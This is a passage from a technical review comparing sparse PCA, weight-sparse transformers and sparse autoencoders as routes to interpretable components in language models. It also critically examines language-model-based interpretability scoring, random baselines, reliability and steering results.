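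The residual stream thus has a privileged basis in practice, but its coordinates need not mean anything, since the models with rotations performed equally well. Coordinates with extreme values have a large variance, so the first component that sparse PCA finds in the stream would probably have its few nonzero weights on them. This component could be misleading because it would look simple and explain a lot of variance, but might only reflect the massive activations described in the previous section.

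### When the inputs themselves are obscure

A basis can also matter to the network yet consist of inputs that people cannot interpret. A single neuron is a component with a cardinality of 1, the sparsest loadings possible. If that neuron is polysemantic, having only one input does not make the component understandable.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide a test that separates the two kinds of sparsity. They trained small language models on children's stories. In some models, only the eight most active neurons in each layer's MLP, the part that applies the nonlinearity, could pass on their values. For each of 100 neurons per model, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text that activated the neuron most, then used it to tell ten new examples that activated the neuron from ten that did not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

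| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse activity | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Every component in this test is one neuron, so the cardinality is always 1, and no model has a constraint on its weights. The increase from 0.667 to 0.866 therefore comes from sparse codes. In these small models, sparse activity required only a modest increase in model size. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 took about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss.

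Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. They use these neurons to trace *circuits*, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Their result is compatible with the low scores in the table, because a circuit can contain few neurons even if each of them is hard to describe.

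### A questionnaire and a gene table

Survey questions meet both conditions, since each is a separate axis and anyone can read it. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues tested six methods on simulated data, then used survey data to compare sparse loadings with sparse weights.

The simulated tables had sparse loadings, sparse weights, or both. They had 100 or 500 rows, 10 to 1,000 columns, and two or three components that accounted for 80% to 100% of the variance. Each of the three kinds of structure had 108 combinations of settings, with 100 tables per combination, for a total of 32,400 tables. Every method received the correct number of components and proportion of zeros, which an analyst of real data would not know.

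Shen and Huang's method did best among those that make the loadings sparse. The best method for sparse weights was GPower, which Michel Journée and colleagues published in 2010. It uses an L1 penalty to choose the variables and then runs ordinary PCA on them. GPower explained more variance than the sparse-loadings methods in most settings, but Shen and Huang's method was better at finding which entries were zero, even for tables built from sparse weights. Matching the method to the structure of the data therefore mattered less than one might expect. The error rates at high sparsity make the methods look more accurate than they are, because if 80% of the true entries and 80% of the estimated ones are zero, even a method that guesses cannot miss more than a quarter of the true zeros.

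The questionnaire had 500 respondents and 240 items, with 48 written for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). Five ordinary principal components explained 24% of the variance. To choose the number of zeros, Guerra-Urzola and colleagues multiplied the proportion of zeros by the variance that the sparse components explained and by the variance that ordinary PCA explained, which is constant. For Shen and Huang's method, this product was largest with 73% zeros, or 64 nonzero loadings per component. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues then gave every method 320 nonzero entries in total.

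The last column of the table gives the number of nonzero entries that fall on items from their component's matched trait. Each component is matched to a different trait, using the matching that makes the total highest. Choosing items at random would give a little over 64.

| Method | Zeros in | Explained variance | Entries on the matching trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Huang | loadings | 18% | 168 of 320 |
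| GPower | weights | 22% | 156 of 320 |
| Zou and colleagues | weights | 13% | 119 of 320 |
| pathSPCA, a greedy search | weights | 9% | 78 of 320 |

GPower's total is not much lower, but it comes from only four traits. Neuroticism items have just three nonzero weights across all five components, while two components consist mainly of openness items. Someone exploring the questionnaire without knowing its design would have missed neuroticism.

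The choice between weights and loadings does not fully explain the results of this comparison. The old practice of varimax rotation followed by thresholding matched the questionnaire best, with 186 entries, while Simplimax, another rotation that aims at sparse loadings, matched only 128.

The gene data came from 14 men without autism and 13 with one of two genetic forms of it. Three ordinary principal components explained 32% of the variance. GPower explained 31% with 97% of the weights set to zero, and its first component separated the autistic men from the others without using the diagnoses. Shen and Huang's method explained almost none of the variance at the same sparsity. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues recommend sparse weights for summarising data and sparse loadings for exploring it, based on results like these.

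Part of the gap in the gene data follows from arithmetic. The analysis standardised the columns, so each contributes the same variance. A column whose loadings are all zero is reconstructed as zeros, so none of its variance is explained. The 4,323 nonzero loadings can cover at most 4,323 of the 43,893 columns, so no choice of loadings could explain more than 9.8% of the variance. Sparse weights don't have this limit, because the few columns they use can help reconstruct all the others.

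A component can have a high proportion of zero weights and still have far too many nonzero ones to read one by one. The gene components average about 1,440 nonzero weights each. They would save a laboratory some measurements, but to interpret them, someone would still have to find out what the genes with nonzero weights have in common.

### Few ingredients, many effects

In some data, dense loadings are simply correct. Nearly every share price moves with the market as a whole, so a market component with many zero loadings would be false. Pelger and Xiong (2019), in *Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions*, therefore make only the weights sparse:

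1. Run ordinary PCA and keep the largest weights of each component, setting the rest to zero.
2. Compute the components' scores from these sparse weights by regression.
3. Regress every variable on the scores to get the loadings, which are not sparse.

This works because the variables with the largest loadings contain the most signal relative to noise. Suppose there is one component, and let s be the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the noise. A single variable with loading λ has a squared correlation with the component of

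λ² / (λ² + 1/s²)

With λ = 1 and s = 1 this is 0.5. Averaging m such variables with independent noise divides the term 1/s² by m, so with 20 variables it is 0.95.

Pelger and Xiong tested the method on a set of share portfolios and a set of macroeconomic series. When they kept 5% to 10% of the variables, the scores had an average correlation of about 97.5% with those of ordinary PCA. The method's first step is the thresholding that Cadima and Jolliffe warned about, but it is safer here because many variables in a large table carry the same information, so the ones that remain can stand in for the rest. It is also safer because the final regression replaces the loadings instead of reusing the thresholded weights.

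A reader who names a sparse component after the few variables with nonzero weights should check the name against the full set of loadings, because the variables with the most signal may not be typical of the others.

### Local features that no penalty asked for

Sparse loadings can also appear when the method penalises only the codes. For example, Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, trained on patches of natural images, learned edge detectors that were each concentrated on a small group of neighbouring pixels. PCA on such patches gives wave-like patterns that extend across the whole patch.

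A ring of four pixels shows where the difference comes from. Each example is a bar that covers two neighbouring pixels and is either bright (+1) or dark (−1) with equal probability. Its four possible positions, (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1), are equally common. Each pixel therefore has a variance of 0.5, neighbours have a covariance of 0.25, and opposite pixels have a covariance of 0. These values are the same all the way round the ring, so the covariance matrix does not single out any position. The principal components are waves of different lengths around the ring. The first is (½, ½, ½, ½), and the next two can be (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71).

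The penalty on the codes depends on how each dictionary describes one example, here the bar (1, 1, 0, 0):

| Components | Nonzero codes | Sum of absolute codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three principal components | 1, 0.71, 0.71 | 2.41 |
| Single pixels | 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| The four bars, scaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

No dictionary of unit-length columns can bring the sum of the absolute codes below 1.41. That sum is at least as large as the length of the vector the codes rebuild, and the two are equal only if every column in use points along that vector. Minimising the penalty therefore gives the bars as columns, and each bar has two zero loadings even though the penalty does not apply to the loadings.

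Sparse PCA limited to two variables would also choose a bar, with a variance of 0.75. But all four bars tie, so the choice of the first one is arbitrary. Its score is also nonzero on three of the four positions.

Sparse codes can be expected to come with sparse loadings when each rarely present cause affects few inputs, as an edge affects few pixels, and the data are expressed in the axes where this holds. Applying a random rotation to the pixels would leave the codes unchanged but make the loadings dense. If the pixels were shuffled instead, each bar would still have two nonzero loadings, but a viewer could no longer see a bar, because interpreting an image component also depends on how the inputs are arranged. Layers write to a residual stream through full matrices, so there is little reason to expect a rarely active feature there to have sparse loadings.

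### Networks with mostly zero weights

Sparse PCA works on fixed data, so its penalty cannot move features that do not line up with the axes, but a network's features can change during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, gradually reducing the number kept until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This sparsity prevents the residual stream from being rotated freely, because a rotation would make zero weights nonzero. Since each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, training favors putting a concept on one coordinate rather than spreading it over many.

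To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each task. They froze every neuron and channel outside the circuit at its average value and counted the remaining connections. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on its task.

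Some of the circuits are simple enough to follow completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unseen inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size. But the six channels of the nesting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and finding the relevant ones without a task in mind would be difficult.

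These models also have moderately sparse codes, with at most a quarter of the activations at each node location allowed to be nonzero, so the results do not isolate the effect of sparse weights. Adding some activation sparsity to sparse weights helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. Sparser weights also made residual stream activations more heavy-tailed, which suggests that sparse loadings can encourage sparse codes as well as the reverse.

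Setting more of a model's weights to zero shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions if the total number of parameters is fixed. Larger models improve on both measures if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes this to suggest that models can become both capable and interpretable. Gao and colleagues are more cautious in their paper. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both the extra computation and the limit on size as problems.

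The circuits may also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on short English stories, found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models, though the difference was clear on only two of three tasks. It also searched for circuits that perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In another test, on a type of sentence not used in the search for circuits, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, while many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero.

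These failures concern how circuits are extracted, not how sparse models are trained. The replication also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may be more faithful, but in the replication it produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule that describes those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply repairs at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of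 nonzero weights whose rules pass on new text.

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, about 99% zeros | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, about 98% zeros | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable rule from 1.5% to 9.6%, but about nine in ten of the weights left in the sparse model still have no rule that passes. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

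For models that already exist, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a *bridge* at each layer that translates between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge has a linear encoder, which keeps only the largest values, and a linear decoder, so it is a sparse autoencoder with the sparse model's residual stream as its latents.

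## How the components fare in tests of interpretability

If a component is active on only a few examples, a reader can look at those examples and name the component after what they share, even if the input axes have no meaning.

In 3.2 million tokens of text, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 is active on 320, and one person could read them all, with some context, in an afternoon. A principal component has a nonzero score on practically every token, so the 320 tokens with the highest scores are only 0.01% of what a reader would have to explain. Sparse activation also makes single tokens easier to interpret. If 64 latents are active on a token, an analyst can describe it with 64 labels, and the labels of the strongest few may be enough.

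*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent in a small language model that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution mainly makes the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Two other latents respond to apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't". The residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes has many of them among its highest values, but its middle and lower values fall on a mix of other tokens. The researchers looked specifically for apostrophe latents, so these examples are not a representative sample.

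*SPARLING* (2023) goes further and states that sparse parameters make only networks of one or two layers interpretable, so understanding larger ones requires sparse activations. The weight-sparse transformers described in the previous section have since weakened the claim about sparse parameters.

### Scoring a component with a language model

Nobody can check 16,000 latents by hand, so researchers let language models do it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the method for neurons in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues apply it as follows:

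1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. Record the component's value on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activity and show five of them, with the values, to GPT-4, which writes a description of what activates the component.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 together with ten other fragments, five of them highly active and five random. GPT-3.5 predicts the component's value on each token.
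4. Correlate the predictions with the real values. The correlation is the component's score.

The scores are often modest. These are the first five latents of one dictionary, in the arbitrary order in which it stores them:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
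| the number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Newer tests usually replace the correlation with yes-or-no judgments, of the kind described in the previous section, about whether a component is active on a text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores interpretability this way, as one of eight measures on which it compares more than 200 autoencoders.

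Both versions of the test give higher marks to rarely active components, and this is partly justified. Suppose a component's score is the sum of m unrelated features with equal variance, and the description predicts one of them perfectly. The correlation between the prediction and the score is then 1/√m, or 0.2 for 25 features. A low mark is appropriate here because a component that mixes 25 features is hard to describe.

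Sparse latents also get a less deserved advantage from the choice of examples. GPT-4 sees only text fragments from the top of each component's range. For a latent active on one token in 1,000, the top 0.1% of tokens contain all the variation. For a component with normally distributed scores, they account for only about 1.1% of the variance, so GPT-4 has to guess how the component behaves over the rest of its range. A yes-or-no test suits dense components even less, because they have no inactive texts. Cunningham and colleagues count a principal component as active on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, which for a symmetric score means half of all tokens. A component that tracked how formal a text is, from very casual to very formal, could be meaningful and still do badly.

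Other biases work against the latents. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier report on the same project, found that in one layer's residual stream the latents scored no higher than the plain coordinates. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, for example one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then separates the active fragments from the random ones without explaining any variation within them. Suppose the values average 8 in the active fragments and 1 in the random ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Predicting 8 for every token in the active fragments and 1 for every token in the random ones gives a correlation of 0.91. When the report scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the latents beat every alternative on both. Scores on random fragments alone are biased against rare latents, because a few hundred random tokens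 seldom contain anything that activates them.

### PCA has stood in for sparse PCA

No published study seems to have run sparse PCA on a language model's activations and compared its components with an autoencoder's on the same test. The usual baseline is ordinary PCA, whose components have neither sparse loadings nor sparse codes. An autoencoder's better score than PCA therefore can't show that sparse codes are better than sparse loadings.

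Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components per method in the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. They compared the autoencoder's latents with PCA, random directions, the stream's own coordinates and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are as far from normally distributed as possible. The latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and barely higher than any other method in the last layer. They suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

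They also tested whether the encoder's offset gave the latents an unfair advantage, since it sets weak responses to zero, while PCA keeps them. They kept only the K strongest principal components on each token, with K equal to the autoencoder's L0, and did the same for ICA. This narrowed the gap only slightly. The autoencoders' advantage also does not depend on an overcomplete dictionary, because autoencoders with fewer latents than input dimensions scored about as well, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

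The coordinates are the closest match to sparse PCA in this comparison, since each is a component with a cardinality of 1. They were no more interpretable than random directions. In the MLP layers, where the axes matter more to the network's computation, many latents still scored higher than the neurons. However, the autoencoders did not train well there, and in some layers fewer than half the latents of a double-width dictionary were active enough to score. Sparse PCA components that combine several coordinates might be more interpretable than single coordinates, but nobody has shown that they are.

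A second experiment did not use the language-model judge. The larger Pythia-410M had to complete a story in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers also ran the model on a version with another name in place of Bob, then copied component values from that run into the original one until the predictions of the two runs matched. They needed fewer latents than principal components to get the same effect, and changed the activations less. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that the sparsity produced it.

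However, the latents lost information. Replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the perplexity from 25 to 40, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

### Changing one attribute and nothing else

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test of the same kind. Llama2-7B, an open language model, correctly answers questions about which continent Paris is in and what language is spoken there. If a set of components represents the continent, then giving those components the values they have for Tokyo should change the model's answer for Paris's continent to Asia but leave its answer for the language as French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged. The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and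 occupations.

PCA and the autoencoder, which had 16,384 latents, learned their components without labels. A linear classifier with an L1 penalty then selected the components that predict each attribute. The other methods used labels from the start. The table gives the scores in per cent on held-out entities and held-out prompts.

| Method | Labels used to learn components | New entities | New prompts |
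|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Best supervised method | intended results of edits | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did no better than swapping the entire activation, so it had not separated the attributes at all. The autoencoder beat it by 8 or 9 points but trailed most of the supervised methods. An edit with no effect would score 50% on a model that answers every question correctly, because it would never change the target and never disturb anything else, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute scores. Huang and colleagues point out that the autoencoder rebuilds the activation imperfectly, so some of its errors may come from the reconstruction rather than from the choice of latents.

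### Autoencoders with random parts

Since then, researchers have asked whether trained autoencoders beat even crude versions of themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. They built each example by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave every autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

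When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, even though it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The autoencoders missed the rare concepts that the case for sparse codes depends on.

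This may partly explain the disagreement that Nelson and colleagues found between training runs. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, latents that appeared in nearly identical form in different dictionaries were easier to interpret than the rest. The descriptions of these recurring latents included the indefinite article "a" and the word "as" in comparisons. An analyst who keeps only recurring latents will therefore get more dependable ones, but they will probably also be simpler and more common.

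Two training runs can learn different dictionaries that both score well on average, so a good score does not show that a dictionary is the only correct one. Cunningham and colleagues saw no bend in the curve of error against L0 that would mark a natural number of active latents, which they took as weak evidence against a single correct decomposition.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with some parts held at or near random values. One version had fixed random decoder columns. A softer version let the columns move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a fixed random encoder and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active per token. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts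 a known concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing is a version of the RAVEL test.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with the softer limit scored 0.88 on interpretability, measured as accuracy in a yes-or-no test, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders and that the usual tests are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

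"Match" is too strong for these results, because no single random version performs as well as the trained autoencoders on every test, and the paper's headline figures use the best random version for each test. With three training runs per version, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. The editing test failed to distinguish the versions on a later layer, where all of them, trained or random, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is what an edit with no effect would get.

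The softer limit also leaves more freedom than it seems to. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions practically every real feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start. This freedom doesn't fully explain the scores, however, because they were still 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing with a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31.

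The encoder trains freely in both versions with a constrained decoder. It determines which texts activate a latent, and the interpretability score measures only that. A latent can therefore be a good detector even if its decoder column points in an almost arbitrary direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Their experiment discredits the tests as evidence about decoder directions, but much less as evidence about what activates a latent.

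Another weakness of probing is that the test picks the latent that best matches a concept, and with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. This problem grows with the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, who found interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. Evidently, a latent can reflect patterns in the text itself even when the network has learned nothing.

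### Whether the scores can be repeated

Interpretability scores depend heavily on how people compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment on each of two models, changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. The table gives the reliability of the correlation score and the yes-or-no test, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

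| What changes | Correlation score | Yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The model that writes the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

The first row is the most worrying, because the result should not depend on which texts happen to be sampled. For the correlation score on Pythia-160M, the choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best latents in one sample were hardly more likely than any others to be among the ten best in the next. By chance, two sets of ten from 250 latents would share 0.4 latents on average.

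A low value here could also occur because the latents are all about equally interpretable, which leaves few stable differences to find and makes even a fairly precise score look unreliable. Averages over many latents are much more stable than individual scores. Across four corpora, the mean score on the yes-or-no test for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Cunningham and colleagues compared averages over 150 components within a single procedure, so these findings weaken their comparison with PCA less than they weaken comparisons between papers or the practice of picking the ten best latents for further study.

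The description is another source of error, because a low score may result from either a confusing latent or a poor description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore adapts the tests to work without descriptions and compares the results with human judgements.

### Missed examples and chance findings

A latent can score well on active examples and still be inactive on other text that fits its description. To test for this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, show a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and have it write ten similar ones. They define the latent's *sensitivity* as the share of the new passages that also activate it.

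Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 2,061 could be tested. The others were too rare, or failed even on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of those tested did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) missed half or more of the new passages, and 23 (2%) missed at least 80%. The share could be higher across the whole dictionary, since the filter removed about four in five of the sampled latents and may have favoured simple ones.

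Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Poor passages therefore do not explain the failures. Absorption explains some of them, but others have no such obvious cause. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues compared, so a wider dictionary may offer labels that are narrower but also less dependable.

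Someone who searches a large dictionary for latents related to a topic has the opposite problem of too many chance matches. If an analyst tests 73,728 latents against one concept and accepts anything significant at the 1% level, about 737 will pass even if none is related to it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes to control such errors with *knockoffs*. The method builds an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the concept. A latent counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its copy by a wide enough margin, and the number of copies that score higher than their originals is used to estimate how many discoveries are false. This limits chance findings, but a latent that passes may still match its description badly.

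### Acting on a model and exploring it

People also hope to use latents to steer a model, but interpretability scores are a poor guide to how well an autoencoder works for this. Wang and colleagues measured both interpretability and steering in their 90 autoencoders. A language model rated steering by judging whether the altered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

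The correlation between interpretability and steering was stronger when fewer latents were active. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160, and slightly but not significantly negative at 520 and 820. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that change the model's next-token probabilities most when amplified. These steered much better, but among them the correlation with interpretability disappeared, probably because the interpretability score depends on the encoder while steering depends on the decoder, and a latent that detects a concept well need not steer well.

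Results like these have somewhat reduced support for autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues cite a benchmark on which even simple methods steered models better than autoencoders did. They also cite negative results that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025, when it gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that most of the disappointing tests concern known concepts. An analyst who already knows the concept can label examples and train a detector specifically for it, so it is unsurprising that the detector wins. RAVEL fits this account, since the methods that learned from labels did best there. An analyst can't label examples of an unknown concept, but a list of latents with short descriptions can suggest what to look for. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses latents this way to explore large collections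 of text. The latents grouped texts differently from ordinary text embeddings, for example by approach to reasoning rather than by subject.

The reply is partly convincing. A hypothesis can come from an unreliable source as long as someone then tests it on the texts, without the latent. A latent that misses half its examples could still draw attention to a real pattern. But the random baselines remain a problem, because an autoencoder with a random encoder also produces describable latents and would suggest hypotheses too. A fair test would count how many hypotheses from the trained and random versions pass an independent check. Disagreement between runs also matters, since an analyst with one dictionary can't know what another would have suggested.

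### Rare activity as a sign of meaning

A component can be meaningful even if it is often active. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 principal components in an MLP layer were highly interpretable, even though the scoring method put dense components at a disadvantage. The later components were no more interpretable than neurons. PCA seems to find a few broad factors that are always present, followed by directions that mean little to a reader.

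Rare activity is not sufficient either. In the same report, random directions did not score noticeably better when a negative offset and a ReLU made them active only on strong matches. In a larger test, the latents of Korznikov and colleagues' random encoder were active on about 0.2% of tokens on average, like those of the trained autoencoder, but only 30% of them reached a score of 0.7. Random latents can still score well because the texts that match even a random direction most strongly often have something in common.

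Among trained latents, how rarely a latent is active is at most weakly related to its quality. Cunningham and colleagues found that heavy-tailed activity, which is typical of rarely active latents, correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.15 to 0.24; their text and table give different figures). Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how often a latent is active and its sensitivity.

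Sparsity has a clearer effect when it is imposed during training. The penalty on the codes was decisive in the experiment with Alice and Bob, and limiting the number of active neurons in the previous section's story models made the neurons much easier to describe. In both cases the directions or the network could adapt to the constraint. Imposing the same rarity of activation afterwards, on directions chosen in some other way, achieves much less.
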